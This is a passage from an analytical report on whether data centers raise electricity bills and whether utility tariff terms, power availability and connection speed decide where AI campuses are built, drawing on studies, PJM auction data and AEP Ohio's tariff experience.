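Developers and many utilities argue that data centers also help cover the grid's costs. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, and a data center contributes to it every hour because it uses power steadily day and night. The president of a South Carolina power supplier said that in 2024 Google paid as much toward the supplier's fixed costs as 136,000 homes did. Pacific Gas & Electric, in California, estimates that each new gigawatt of demand can lower its customers' bills by 1 percent. Several of the largest technology companies have signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

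Beer and colleagues at the consultancy E3 collect the evidence for this view. They examined 11 quantitative studies and concluded that none showed other customers subsidizing data centers in the past. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, funded the work and reviewed it before publication. E3 also estimated what Dominion's GS-5 rate would recover from an absent data center.

Two of the main studies are by E3. One, which Amazon funded, found that Amazon's data centers in four utility territories paid an average of $3.4 million more per facility than the extra cost of serving them. The other, for a research commission of Virginia's legislature, found that data centers there were paying their proportional share of generation, transmission and distribution costs.

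The Virginia finding answers a narrow question, because a data center that pays its proportional share can still raise everyone's rates if new equipment costs more than old, as in the $200 million example. The Virginia study warned that rapid growth was unlikely to lower rates soon without large investments in plants and lines ahead of the new demand. It also warned that regulators update cost shares only periodically. While data center demand is growing quickly, data centers may pay too little and other customers too much until the next update. The Amazon study looked at each facility in isolation, and its projections to 2030 left out changes in the wider balance of supply and demand.

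Beer and colleagues also reply directly to the Harvard paper. They write that regulators still review confidential contracts to check whether the revenue covers the extra cost, and that deposits and long contracts now deal with most of the risk of stranded costs. The argument about deposits and long contracts is convincing for the wires that a tariff covers. The argument about regulators is weaker, because Martin and Peskoe read the orders and found little sign of such checks.

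### What happened to prices

Arguments about motive and method can't show what happened to bills. Several economists have tried to measure it.

Comparing electricity prices in states with many data centers to those in states with few would mislead, because developers may prefer places where they expect power to stay cheap. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) looked for something that affects where data centers go but does not otherwise affect electricity prices. They chose the length of each state's highways in the 1947 plan for the interstate system, because fiber-optic cables, which data centers need, usually follow those highways. Their method, called an instrumental variable, uses only the data center growth that highway length predicts, after adjusting for each state's population and economic output.

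They estimate that between 2015 and 2024 a 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4 percent, and a doubling lowered them by about 3.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 12.1 percent). They calculate that data centers cut the average household's rates by 6 percent from 2019 to 2024, but that figure uses the estimate for the whole ten years. Their estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large, which would make the cut about 3 percent.

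Highway length predicts data center growth only weakly in the study's main version, but a test designed for that problem still ruled out a price increase. The larger worry is that highway length might be related to power prices in some other way. Because the 1947 highway plan never changes, the method has to compare states within a region rather than each state with its own past. A state with long highways may differ from its neighbors in other ways that affect prices, such as how far apart its customers live. Simpler regressions without the highways also gave negative effects, but much smaller ones, of 1 percent or less for a doubling. The study is good evidence that data centers didn't noticeably raise average state prices before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered them by several percent.

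In *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) studied only the wholesale price of energy. They listed more than 3,000 coal, gas and oil generating units with their capacities and running costs. For each hour from 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, they calculated the cheapest way to meet each region's demand with and without the data centers. Nobody publishes how much power each data center uses, so they ran the calculations under four assumptions about it.

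They found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent nationwide. In the region that includes Virginia and the Carolinas, the increase was about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10 percent. In Texas, which had the second-largest concentration of data centers, it was under $1. They think the likely reason is how quickly Texas has built new supply. For 2028, they project increases of about 20 percent if construction is moderate and 50 percent if every planned data center opens and is heavily used.

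Their model holds existing plants and power flows between regions fixed, so it captures the short run, before developers build new plants in response to higher prices. It also leaves out the cost of wires. Kay and colleagues say the effect on fixed costs could be an increase or a decrease.

Two county-level studies suggest that data centers raise local electricity prices. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) predicted where data centers would go by combining the growth of large data centers outside the United States with old features of the landscape, such as terrain that made long-distance cable routes cheap to build. Their measure did not systematically predict how counties would fare before the recent expansion, which supports the method. After the expansion began, they found gains in employment, wages and house prices, followed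 by increases in electricity prices. In a working paper reviewed by Beer and colleagues, Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of the Georgia Institute of Technology estimate an electricity price increase of about 5 percent in counties that share their utility with few neighbors. The typical data center in that study was only 10 megawatts, so the estimate may be a poor guide to the effects of a frontier campus.

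### What could happen in Texas

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs*, modeled the Texas grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data center projects running, totaling 38.9 gigawatts. They found the cheapest mix of new plants, batteries and lines to serve the projects, then calculated what households would pay from May to October using the weather of each year from 2019 to 2023.

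With 2023's weather, households paid 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 more a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices, which rose from an average of $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour, accounted for 68 percent of the increase. Regulated charges for new transmission accounted for the rest. Across the five weather years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kilowatt-hour.

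The increase depended heavily on where developers could build new power plants. In the main case, they could expand gas plants only at existing sites. When they could also build beside the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents, mostly because wholesale prices rose less.

The rules for sharing transmission costs mattered less. Data centers paid about $0.82 billion of the $2.72 billion annual cost of the new lines. If they avoided the peak hours that set each customer's share, they would pay none of it, and the household increase would be 1.87 cents instead of 1.64. Texas is reviewing its formula for this reason, under the same 2025 law that requires developers to prove they control their land.

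The figures depend on strong assumptions. Developers will probably not build every announced project, but with a quarter of the projects, the wholesale part of the increase fell only from 1.12 to 0.67 cents. The transmission calculation appears to count only the new lines. Under a formula based on the peak, data centers would also take on part of the cost of the existing network, which would offset some of the increase. Zhou and colleagues describe their results as modeled impacts, not forecasts of actual bills.

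### Why the findings can all be right

Kay and colleagues measured only the wholesale energy part of the bill, while Watten and colleagues measured the whole bill. Energy makes up about half of the retail price, so a wholesale increase of 2 to 6 percent would raise retail prices by 1 to 3 percent if nothing else changed. Retail prices could still fall if data centers paid enough toward wires and other fixed costs, which seems to have been common before 2025, when many grids had spare capacity.

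The results also differ because the studies cover different years. Watten and colleagues' data stop in 2024. They expect new demand to lower average prices as long as builders can add capacity freely, but they list reasons why this may no longer hold, including a backlog of gas turbine orders and a shortage of transformers. They also warn that if the expected demand never comes, average prices will rise because fewer customers will share the cost of the new equipment.

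*Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why the shortage is hard to avoid. A large data center can often arrive within 12 to 24 months, while new plants and lines typically take three to seven years. Until then, everyone in the region bids for the output of existing plants.

A state's average price can fall while customers near a cluster of data centers pay more, especially if a small utility has to build a new substation and recover the cost from few people. A campus in one state can also raise prices in another. Watten and colleagues found no significant effects on neighboring states, but highway length was a very poor predictor in their test.

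The historical studies are not a safe guide for a frontier campus, because they mostly cover facilities of tens of megawatts that joined grids with spare capacity. A gigawatt campus usually needs new power plants and lines, and whether it helps or hurts other customers depends on what that equipment costs and who pays for it.

### What a state tariff can reach

A state commission has the most control over who pays for wires. When a utility builds a substation for one campus, the commission knows what it cost, and the tariff assigns that cost to the campus. But when PJM shares the cost of a regional line among many utilities, a tariff in one state does not protect customers in the others. During Ohio's tariff case, neighboring utilities complained that if AEP built lines for data centers that never arrived, its share of regional demand would stay low and customers in other territories would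 pay for the unneeded lines.

Where a utility owns its power plants, the commission can also assign the cost of new generation to the campus, as Louisiana does. In states with retail competition, the campus and the households buy from the same regional market, and the main risk is that the campus raises the price for everyone.

PJM's capacity market is the clearest case. Its auctions set one price for nearly all the generating capacity the region buys. For the delivery year that began in mid-2025, the price jumped from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day. Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the increase to growth in forecast demand, nearly all of it from data centers. The rest came from plant retirements and changes in PJM's rules, such as giving gas plants less credit after many failed in a winter storm.

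PJM's independent market monitor reached a similar estimate, finding that data centers were responsible for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions, as Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. That share is a little under $500 for each of the region's 65 million people, though businesses and the data centers themselves pay much of it. The closeness of the two estimates matters because one comes from consultants working for the data center industry.

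A tariff can't recover this money. PJM (2026) announced in July that its latest auction had secured 138,318 megawatts. If a new campus raised the auction price by $10 per megawatt-day, buyers across the region would pay about $505 million more over a year. The campus, which needs roughly 1,000 megawatts, would pay less than $4 million of that. It would pay the same price as every other buyer, so a commission would have no unpaid cost to assign to it. Most of the extra money would go to the owners of existing plants.

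The price increase is supposed to encourage companies to build new plants, which would eventually bring the price down, but so far this has not worked well. After the price jump, PJM and Pennsylvania's governor agreed on a temporary cap. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that the July auction reached the cap and still left a larger reserve shortfall than before. While prices are at the cap, another campus increases the shortfall but not the price.

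A state commission can respond by dividing capacity costs differently, so that data centers as a class pay a larger share of the utility's market purchases. Martin and Peskoe say that commissions rarely do this. Where a campus buys from a competing supplier, the commission doesn't set the campus's supply price. A commission in New Jersey also has no power to bill a campus in Virginia, even if that campus raises prices in New Jersey.

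Ohio's August 2026 limits on default supply show how far a state with retail competition can go in protecting households from data center costs. PUCO (2026) requires AEP Ohio to use separate auctions or spot-market purchases for data centers that fall back on default supply, which keeps the cost of serving them out of the household rate. But both groups' power comes from the same regional market, so if data centers push up the PJM price, the households' next auction will cost more too.

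PJM's proposed remedy is a "backstop" auction that would offer new power plants long contracts. Under the version it proposed in April, PJM would sign contracts of two to 15 years for about 15 gigawatts on behalf of local utilities. Unless those utilities have terms that make data centers pay, their other customers would be responsible for the contracts. PJM has acknowledged that the plan depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*.

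Others want PJM to count less of the expected demand. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to delay this month's regular auction until it takes data centers out of its forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026). They argue that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. But if PJM leaves out data centers that do get built, it will have bought too little capacity to serve them.

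### What would settle the dispute

The most useful new evidence would be retail bills from mid-2025 onward, when higher capacity prices began to reach customers. Economists could compare the bills of households in PJM with those of similar households elsewhere. Within PJM, they could compare households in states where utilities own power plants with those in states where they don't. If bills rose much more where customers depend on the wholesale market, that would confirm that wholesale prices are the problem and that state tariffs have not solved it.

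Commissions could settle much of the argument about secret contracts by publishing, after a delay of a few years, what each large data center paid and what the utility spent to serve it. They would have to report both average and incremental costs, because each side prefers the measure that supports its case. Rate cases after the new tariffs take effect will provide some of this information, but only if campuses have opened by then.

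Whether new power plants come online will also matter. In Texas, heavy construction seems to have kept the effect of data centers on prices small so far. If PJM's prices fall once developers can connect new plants, the increases will have been a temporary cost of growth. If prices stay at the cap for years, the Dallas Fed projections will look more realistic than the historical average.

Part of the dispute is about fairness, which data can't resolve. Utilities have long charged new customers average costs, so existing customers have helped pay for new suburbs. Martin and Peskoe argue that data centers are different because a few rich companies cause the grid expansion and can easily pay for it. Industry could reply that the new lines will also serve other people, and that no other new customer has to pay the full cost it adds.

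If data centers lower bills, a commission has a reason to accept shorter contracts and smaller deposits to attract them. Beer and colleagues make a version of this argument, warning that very strict protections can limit the savings that other customers would share. If data centers raise bills, commissions will face pressure for higher minimum charges and more collateral. Public opinion already leans that way. In a Gallup poll that Watten and colleagues cite, about 70 percent of Americans opposed data centers near their homes. In PJM, commissions may keep tightening their tariffs even if the tariffs work as intended, because household bills are rising and the tariff is the part they control.

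## The case that electricity terms decide where campuses go

If commissions keep tightening their tariffs, developers can take their projects to states with less demanding terms. In *Data Center Tariff Undermines Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, predicts that companies will still build their data centers, but in other states. Its analyst Aswin Prabhakar calls the result "a long-term loss for Ohio."

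Prabhakar's policy brief, *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), also argues that the tariff will hurt the households it is supposed to protect. AEP planned a large grid expansion around data centers. Prabhakar expects that if strict terms send the data centers to other states, or lead them to generate their own power, AEP will build the lines anyway and charge its remaining customers for them.

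That last step is the weakest, because AEP Ohio told regulators in a February 2026 letter that it would plan transmission around the contracts developers had signed. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* describes the letter. If the utility follows that plan, it will avoid building many of the unneeded lines that worry Prabhakar.

Trade groups object more to the terms themselves. The Data Center Coalition, a national industry group, said it was "very disappointed" when Ohio's commission adopted AEP Ohio's settlement (WYSU, 2025). The coalition says its members will pay the full cost of serving them (News From The States).

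A utility with spare plants and lines gains from every new customer, so it has a reason to offer discounts, as Duke did when competing for a large customer. State officials who want jobs and tax revenue also have a reason to favor discounts, and laws like those in Kansas and Mississippi make them easier to grant. But a utility with more applicants than it can serve loses little by being strict. AEP Ohio, which wrote the Ohio tariff, had stopped connecting new data centers in 2023 because its grid around Columbus was full.

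Electricity terms could influence a developer's choice of state through the price of power, the size of the commitment and the developer's place in the interconnection queue. Each of these factors affects a different kind of developer.

### Price

Utilities structure their rates so differently that developers have trouble comparing them. *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by E3, calculates what the same data center would pay in four states. The example is a 25-megawatt site with an 89 percent load factor, connected directly to the transmission system. The study applies two Dominion rates in Virginia (GS-5 and the older GS-4) and the rates of Georgia Power, Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) in Illinois and Oncor in Texas.

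Utilities in Illinois and Texas only deliver electricity, so for those states Feng and colleagues added the cost of energy at three-year average wholesale prices. For Illinois they also added the price from PJM's latest capacity auction.

The table below gives their average charges. The "sum of the charges" column converts the demand charge to cents per kilowatt-hour and adds it to the others. At this load factor, a customer uses about 7,800 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt of peak demand, so a demand charge of $244 comes to about 3.1 cents per kilowatt-hour.

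| Rate | Demand charge per kW per year | Energy charge per kWh | Riders and other charges per kWh | Sum of the charges per kWh | Total given by Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion GS-4, Virginia | $140 | 3.26¢ | 1.49¢ | 6.55¢ | 6.54¢ |
| Dominion GS-5, Virginia | $244 | 3.36¢ | 1.49¢ | 7.98¢ | 7.96¢ |
| Georgia Power | none | 9.43¢ | none | 9.43¢ | 9.43¢ |
| ComEd, Illinois | $383 | 2.91¢ | 1.04¢ | 8.86¢ | 8.86¢ |
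| Oncor, Texas | $44 | 6.67¢ | 0.92¢ | 8.15¢ | 5.44¢ |

The totals run from 5.44 to 9.43 cents, but the ranking of the states is unreliable. The study's text describes ComEd's bill as the highest, while its figures put Georgia Power's higher. The Texas total is lower than the energy charge it should include, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Depending on which is wrong, Texas is either the cheapest state by more than a cent or more expensive than both Virginia rates.

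ComEd has no special tariff for data centers on the transmission system, so Feng and colleagues used a rate that includes the cost of local distribution equipment. A campus that doesn't use that equipment might pay less.

The comparison between the two Virginia rates is more reliable because it uses one utility and the same assumptions. GS-5 costs about 22 percent more than GS-4, mostly because of its higher demand charges for transmission and distribution. For the 25-megawatt data center, the difference is about $2.8 million a year. At the same rates and load factor, a gigawatt campus would pay about $110 million more a year.

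A gigawatt campus would pay between $225 million and $310 million more a year at the highest of the five rates than at the lowest, depending on which Texas figure is right. These numbers are rough because a utility would probably have to build new plants to supply a gigawatt and might charge a different price. Feng and colleagues also leave out collateral, exit fees and connection times, because utilities handle them too differently to compare.

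Electricity prices matter most to companies that sell computing at low margins and run their sites for many years. Landlords usually pass the power bill on to their tenants. A company training frontier models would notice an extra $200 million a year, but electricity is a small part of the campus's total cost, so the company is unlikely to give up a better site for cheaper power alone.

The risk of a price change also differs by state. A data center in Illinois or Texas is exposed to wholesale market prices, while customers of a utility that owns its plants mostly avoid that risk. A large technology company can limit the risk by signing long-term supply contracts, which a startup with weak credit would find harder to do.

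### The size of the commitment

Collateral mostly affects developers with weaker finances. For the gigawatt Ohio campus in the earlier example, it came to about $553 million. The largest technology companies would not have to post it because they would pass AEP Ohio's credit and cash test, but a startup with no credit rating would, even if it had raised several billion dollars from investors.

If a bank charged 2 percent a year for a letter of credit, $553 million of collateral would cost the developer about $11 million a year. The bank would probably also want the developer to set aside assets to cover any payout. A developer that builds sites before finding tenants could then run out of credit after one or two projects.

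AEP Ohio's rules also let such a developer count a financial sponsor's credit and cash as its own if the sponsor signs the contract too. A small developer could bring in a wealthy partner or sell the site to a company that meets the test. The collateral rule may therefore change who builds in Ohio more than it moves projects out of the state.

Rich companies care about the length of the contract instead. According to New Project Media, technology companies and the Data Center Coalition pushed for shorter contracts and a more flexible ramp in Ohio. These companies can easily afford a minimum bill of $1.1 billion over 12 years, but they don't know how much computing they will need in Columbus a decade from now. If a tenant's lease ends before the landlord's power contract does, the landlord must pay the minimum bill until it finds a new tenant.

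In 2024 AEP Ohio asked for rules that would make data centers pay for 90 to 95 percent of their projected demand in their first ten years, according to RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*. The settlement the commission adopted has an 85 percent minimum for large sites. Developers weakened the terms somewhat, or at least AEP Ohio made concessions to win other parties' support.

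### A place in the queue

A developer can accept a utility's price and contract and still wait years for power. Queue rules determine who waits, and AEP Ohio's rules favor developers that apply early. The utility tries to study requests in the order they arrive, within 45 days, or 60 if the site needs upgrades to the regional transmission system. It groups sites that need the same upgrade and connects them as the upgrade adds capacity.

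The 60-day limit for signing a contract is hardest on developers that still need to raise money. A company with enough cash of its own can decide in that time, but a startup might have to raise hundreds of millions of dollars after learning its connection date, with no guarantee that investors will agree within two months.

Queue rules can also make a state more attractive. Utility Dive reports that some utilities offer faster connections or lower minimum bills to customers that bring their own power or agree to use less when the grid is strained. Developers with on-site power or work they can delay would benefit most.

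In Columbus, the two-year halt on new connections may have sent more projects elsewhere than the tariff did. Between 2023 and July 2025, a new data center could not join the queue for AEP Ohio's power there on any terms. When PUCO approved the tariff, it ordered the utility to lift the halt, so building in Columbus became easier under the tariff than it had been just before.

### AEP Ohio's list of projects

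AEP Ohio's experience is the best-known evidence on whether strict terms drive projects away. When the utility asked for a tariff in May 2024, it said it faced 30,000 megawatts of potential new demand. Its customers' combined peak in recent years has been 8,000 to 10,500 megawatts, according to Evans in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*.

After AEP Ohio's tariff took effect in July 2025, developers had to pay for a study to stay in line for a connection. They requested studies of 36 sites totaling 13,023 megawatts, about 360 megawatts each on average. AEP Ohio then gave them connection plans and contracts, and by February 2026 they had signed for 5,642 megawatts, which the utility expects to connect by 2030.

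| | Central Ohio | Rest of AEP Ohio's territory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers asked for studies | 9,808 MW | 3,215 MW | 13,023 MW |
| Developers signed contracts | 4,842 MW | 800 MW | 5,642 MW |
| Share signed | 49% | 25% | 43% |

Developers had signed contracts with AEP Ohio for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff. The utility now has 17,861 megawatts of data centers under contract in total, roughly twice the peak demand of all its existing customers, and expects them to come online by 2035.

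AEP Ohio called the tariff a success for "effectively filtering" out speculative projects. The head of Ohio's commission made a similar point in May 2026 testimony published by the Ohio Legislature, saying that 5,642 megawatts was "still a lot of load" but far less than 30,000.

The president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members are large electricity users, told Evans that the 30,000 megawatts was "AEP's speculative claim to the media" and that the utility never used it as a forecast for planning. He said AEP had not lowered the forecast it sends to PJM, and that AEP's progress report proved nothing.

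The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026) argues that AEP Ohio's recent forecasts inflated an already large number of likely projects. Another of the association's releases, *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026), reports that the commission's staff found AEP Ohio had significantly overstated the demand growth it used to set a transmission charge. The staff found that the utility had counted some data center demand more than once, and AEP Ohio accepted the corrected numbers.

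That finding gives the manufacturers a good reason to distrust AEP's forecasts, but the staff were examining the forecast behind one charge, not the 30-gigawatt figure. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has also used that figure when it was convenient. In November 2026, it described the fall from 30 gigawatts to just over 5 on its *Energy* news page as a warning about "projections that can influence decisions" worth billions of dollars. If AEP never used the 30 gigawatts for planning, the fall is weak evidence about the forecasts it did use.

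The association and the Buckeye Institute both oppose the tariff, but their arguments conflict. The tariff did not hurt Ohio by driving away projects that were never real, and if it drove away real ones, the 30,000 megawatts included real demand.

### Where the missing projects went

Developers dropped requests for about 17,000 megawatts before paying for a study. The study fee was too small to deter a developer with a serious plan for a large campus, so most of these projects were probably speculative or duplicates of requests the same developers had made elsewhere. Some requests may also have been out of date, since the halt began two years earlier. A few serious developers might have left after reading the new tariff, but they would have given up their place to save very little money, without first seeing what AEP Ohio could offer.

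The other 7,400 megawatts dropped out after developers had paid for studies and seen their contracts. Strict terms could have driven real projects away from Ohio at this stage. But developers had also learned when AEP Ohio expected to connect them, so one that turned down a contract may have objected to the collateral, the date or both.

AEP Ohio applied the same terms across its territory, but developers signed for half of the megawatts they had requested in central Ohio and only a quarter of those requested elsewhere. If the terms were the main reason developers left, the two shares should be closer. Other factors seem to have mattered, such as how far along the projects were or how quickly each part of the grid could serve them. But with only 36 sites, a couple of large ones could account for much of the difference.

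Some of the Ohio projects may have moved to Texas. AEP's Texas utility had 36 gigawatts of large projects backed by letters of agreement in early 2026, up from 13 the previous fall, according to Utility Dive. More than half of AEP's data center demand on the Texas grid came from the largest cloud companies. The 23-gigawatt increase was about three times the amount that dropped out in Ohio after the studies, so Texas could have absorbed all of it. But Texas was also attracting projects from other places, and the totals don't show whether any of its new projects had left Ohio.

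Moving to a neighboring state would have helped less. Regulators in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia have also approved large-load tariffs for AEP's utilities, and a similar proposal was pending in Michigan. As more states adopt these tariffs, developers looking for easier terms would have to go farther or find a utility that still negotiates special contracts.

Other projects may have shrunk. A developer that asked for 500 megawatts and signed for 300 would account for 200 of the missing megawatts without leaving Ohio. AEP Ohio reported only totals, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened.

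The utility has records that would settle most of this. It could publish a list of the 36 sites, without company names, showing the megawatts requested, the connection date offered, the megawatts signed for and whether the developer had to post collateral. If developers that had to post collateral dropped out much more often than the others, after allowing for the connection date, the size of the commitment made a difference.

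To find out whether projects moved, regulators would have to check whether the developers that left made requests to utilities in other states over the following year. That would be difficult without the developers' names, but the state commissions could share them privately. If a developer made a similar request elsewhere soon after refusing the Ohio contract, the project probably moved. If it had made that request long before, it was probably proposing the same project in several states, and Ohio may have been only a backup.

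A case on AEP Ohio's long-term forecast may provide more evidence. The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, filed testimony in the case in September, according to its *State and Federal Filings*. Ohio Senate Bill 457 would require utilities to verify more of the large projects they include in forecasts.

### The appeal

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft joined the manufacturers in asking Ohio's commission to reconsider the tariff. When the commission refused, the manufacturers appealed to the state's Supreme Court on November 3, 2025, as they announced in *OMA Asks Ohio Supreme Court to Overturn PUCO's Discriminatory Rate Plan Decision* (2025). The Supreme Court of Ohio (2025) allowed AEP Ohio to join the case to defend the tariff. Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the state's consumer advocate filed a brief on the same side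 in March 2026. The case was still before the court in late October.

The manufacturers argue that a utility cannot single out one industry without showing that it costs more to serve. They also say the commission relied on "overstated and speculative transmission concerns," according to Mahoning Matters. They fear that utilities will impose similar terms on factories next. AEP Ohio answers that the tariff makes data centers pay their fair share and avoids stranded costs.

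In 2024, the manufacturers and data center companies supported a rival settlement that would have created a tariff for "energy intensive customers" instead of one for data centers. AMP (2025), which supplies power to city-owned utilities, and Buckeye Power, which supplies Ohio's rural cooperatives, opposed it in a joint brief. They supported AEP Ohio's version and described the case as unprecedented.

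If the court sides with the manufacturers, AEP Ohio may have to extend its terms to other large customers or prove that data centers differ from them. Either would take time, and developers might get easier terms in the meantime. Legislators could also intervene, and the manufacturers warn that House Bill 646 would write AEP's approach into state law.

### Developers and states that shape the terms

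The largest developers try to write the terms a state sets, whereas the warning that strict terms drive projects away assumes that developers only respond to them. In May 2026, Microsoft asked Nevada's utility commission to approve what it called a Ratepayer Protection Tariff. Under the proposal, large customers would pay for equipment built for them and keep paying standard charges for the wider grid (Wilden, 2026, *Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs*).

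Microsoft would not propose this if paying for its own equipment made Nevada unattractive. The proposal probably also benefits the company, because a rule that applies to everyone is more predictable than a negotiation and because Microsoft can pay for a substation more easily than a smaller competitor can. The proposal also appears to keep shared upgrades in ordinary rates, unlike Pennsylvania's model tariff, so other Nevada customers could still pay part of the cost of a distant line that the utility built because of Microsoft.

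Trade groups also try to influence the terms early. Fykes, the Data Center Coalition's energy policy director, praised Pennsylvania's commission for consulting the industry before utilities made their own proposals. The coalition's members include 36 leading data center owners and operators, so its position has influence in many states.

Under the White House pledge, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have also promised to pay for new generation and grid upgrades, and to pay special rates, wherever they build. If they keep that promise everywhere, a state has less to gain from offering them a discount and less to lose from requiring them to pay. In *Big Tech Pledge Raises Fresh Questions About AEP's Data Center Tariff* (2026), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association doubts that the pledge will have much practical effect.

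States can compete by offering more power as well as lower prices. Ohio's legislature is considering House Bill 862, which would let the state's utilities own power plants again after more than 25 years. According to the manufacturers' association, which opposes the bill, large customers would pay for construction at first, but utilities could postpone recovering some costs and might later charge other customers for them. This arrangement could be as valuable to a developer as a discount, but other customers would take on some of the risk that the AEP Ohio tariff was meant to remove.

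A state that withdrew its discounts while its neighbors kept theirs would provide a cleaner test than Ohio's queue. If its share of new campuses fell soon afterward while the wait for power stayed the same, the discounts had probably been attracting projects. But states tend to withdraw discounts when they have more demand than they can serve, so a fall in new projects could also mean the grid was full.

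Ohio may provide a better comparison. The manufacturers' association has negotiated an agreement with AES Ohio, the utility around Dayton, that relies more on upfront payment. FirstEnergy, which serves much of northern Ohio, has its own data center tariff before the commission. All three utilities are in PJM, and developers in their territories face the same state taxes and laws. If one utility's terms are much easier and its wait for power is no shorter, a shift of new campuses toward its territory would be strong evidence that developers choose sites partly by the terms.

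## The case that speed and available power decide

A developer can choose between Ohio's terms and those of Texas only if both states can deliver power when the developer needs it. On the rival view, this is rare, so developers look for the few places that can supply a campus soon and accept the price and contract offered there.

### Four screens before price

Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, describe site selection as a process with two stages. Operators first rule out every place that lacks one of four things:

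- enough high-voltage power
- a connection to a long-distance fiber-optic line
- land where local rules allow heavy industrial use
- large volumes of city or surface water, if the campus will use water for cooling

Operators compare costs, tax incentives and local deals only among the places that are left.

Fiber limits an AI campus less than it limits other data centers, because the campus needs a cable but not nearby users. According to Rice Business' *What Really Drives Data Center Location Decisions in the U.S.?*, hospitals and financial firms often pay for space in a city to avoid network delays, while many AI workloads run more efficiently from distant, cheaper sites. Land is getting harder to find. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a summary of Bahar and Wright's research, reports that more than 100 communities have enacted moratoriums on data centers.

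Power comes first in choosing a site because a campus needs so much of it. A modern "hyperscale" campus, built for a large cloud or AI company, needs 100 to 500 megawatts around the clock, about ten times as much as a typical factory, and a frontier campus can need several times more than other hyperscale campuses. Bahar and Wright explain that such a load usually needs a transmission line of 345 kilovolts or higher, which can draw on several power plants and carry the load without disrupting the local network. A county that already has a substation on such a line can host a campus at little extra cost, while any other county has to wait several years for the utility to plan and build a substation.

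Bahar and Wright give this account as background to a study of jobs and don't test it directly, but their data allow a partial check. They found 93 counties that received their first large data center between 2008 and 2024, leaving out older hubs such as Northern Virginia. Another 868 counties had at least one 345-kilovolt substation but never received a large data center. Counties with more of these substations gained more data center capacity as the industry grew, but this explained less than 5 percent of the differences that remained after Bahar and Wright adjusted for county and year. Manufacturing and finance also grew faster in those counties, so the link may partly reflect that these places were growing anyway.

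A big substation seems to be necessary but far from sufficient. Most of the 868 counties may have had no spare capacity on their lines, which would fit the view that available power decides location. If many of them did have spare capacity, operators must have chosen among them for other reasons, and price, taxes and contract terms could have mattered more.

### What a nearby line saves

If no suitable line runs near a site, the grid owner needs a permit and time to build one. In Iowa, the transmission company ITC Midwest applied in July 2024 to build 345-kilovolt and 161-kilovolt lines across four counties. The Iowa Utilities Commission (IUC) held a hearing a year later and approved the $221 million project in December 2025, according to IUC's *Project to build 345 kV and 161 kV lines spans four counties* (2025). ITC Midwest then had two years to build the lines, so they could take almost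 three and a half years from application to completion, not counting earlier planning.

The owner of an existing power line can add to it instead of finding a new route. Near Cedar Rapids, ITC Midwest is adding a second circuit to an existing 345-kilovolt line and planned to energize a new substation by March 2026 to serve growing demand.

The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a set of databases from the research group Epoch AI. A power line extension can take up to six and a half years, by Kahrl and Frick's figures. A developer that started building on the day it applied for power could therefore finish the campus and then wait four and a half years for the line.

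A nearby line doesn't help if it has no room, as developers found during AEP Ohio's halt in Columbus.

### What cheaper power is worth

Epoch AI models a typical data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by a large US technology company and powered entirely by the grid. It estimates that the data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. That includes the cost of the chips and buildings, spread over their working lives, and a return on the money invested.

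The electricity share follows from Epoch AI's inputs. The equipment draws 71 percent of its maximum power on average. Cooling and other overhead add 14 percent, so the site draws about 809 megawatts on average and uses 7.1 terawatt-hours a year. At Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total.

Suppose one state's power costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour more than another's, roughly the gap between the highest rate and the lowest reliable rate in E3's comparison of utility bills. The campus would pay about $213 million more a year, which is 2.5 percent of its annual cost, or the cost of owning and running it for nine days. At the higher load factor E3 assumed, a campus drawing a full gigawatt at its peak would pay about $234 million more, or ten days' worth.

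The result depends most on how long the chips last. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The price gap is 1.6 percent of the total in the first case and 3 percent in the second.

CRA's *The economics behind data center growth* (2025), a consultancy's analysis, also concludes that energy and generating capacity may be a relatively small factor in the economics of a data center. Axios' *When (any) price is right* says this is why rich technology companies volunteer to pay for their own power, but adds that shortages could push prices high enough to matter. At twice the electricity price Epoch AI uses, electricity would make up about 13 percent of the campus's cost.

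### What a delay costs

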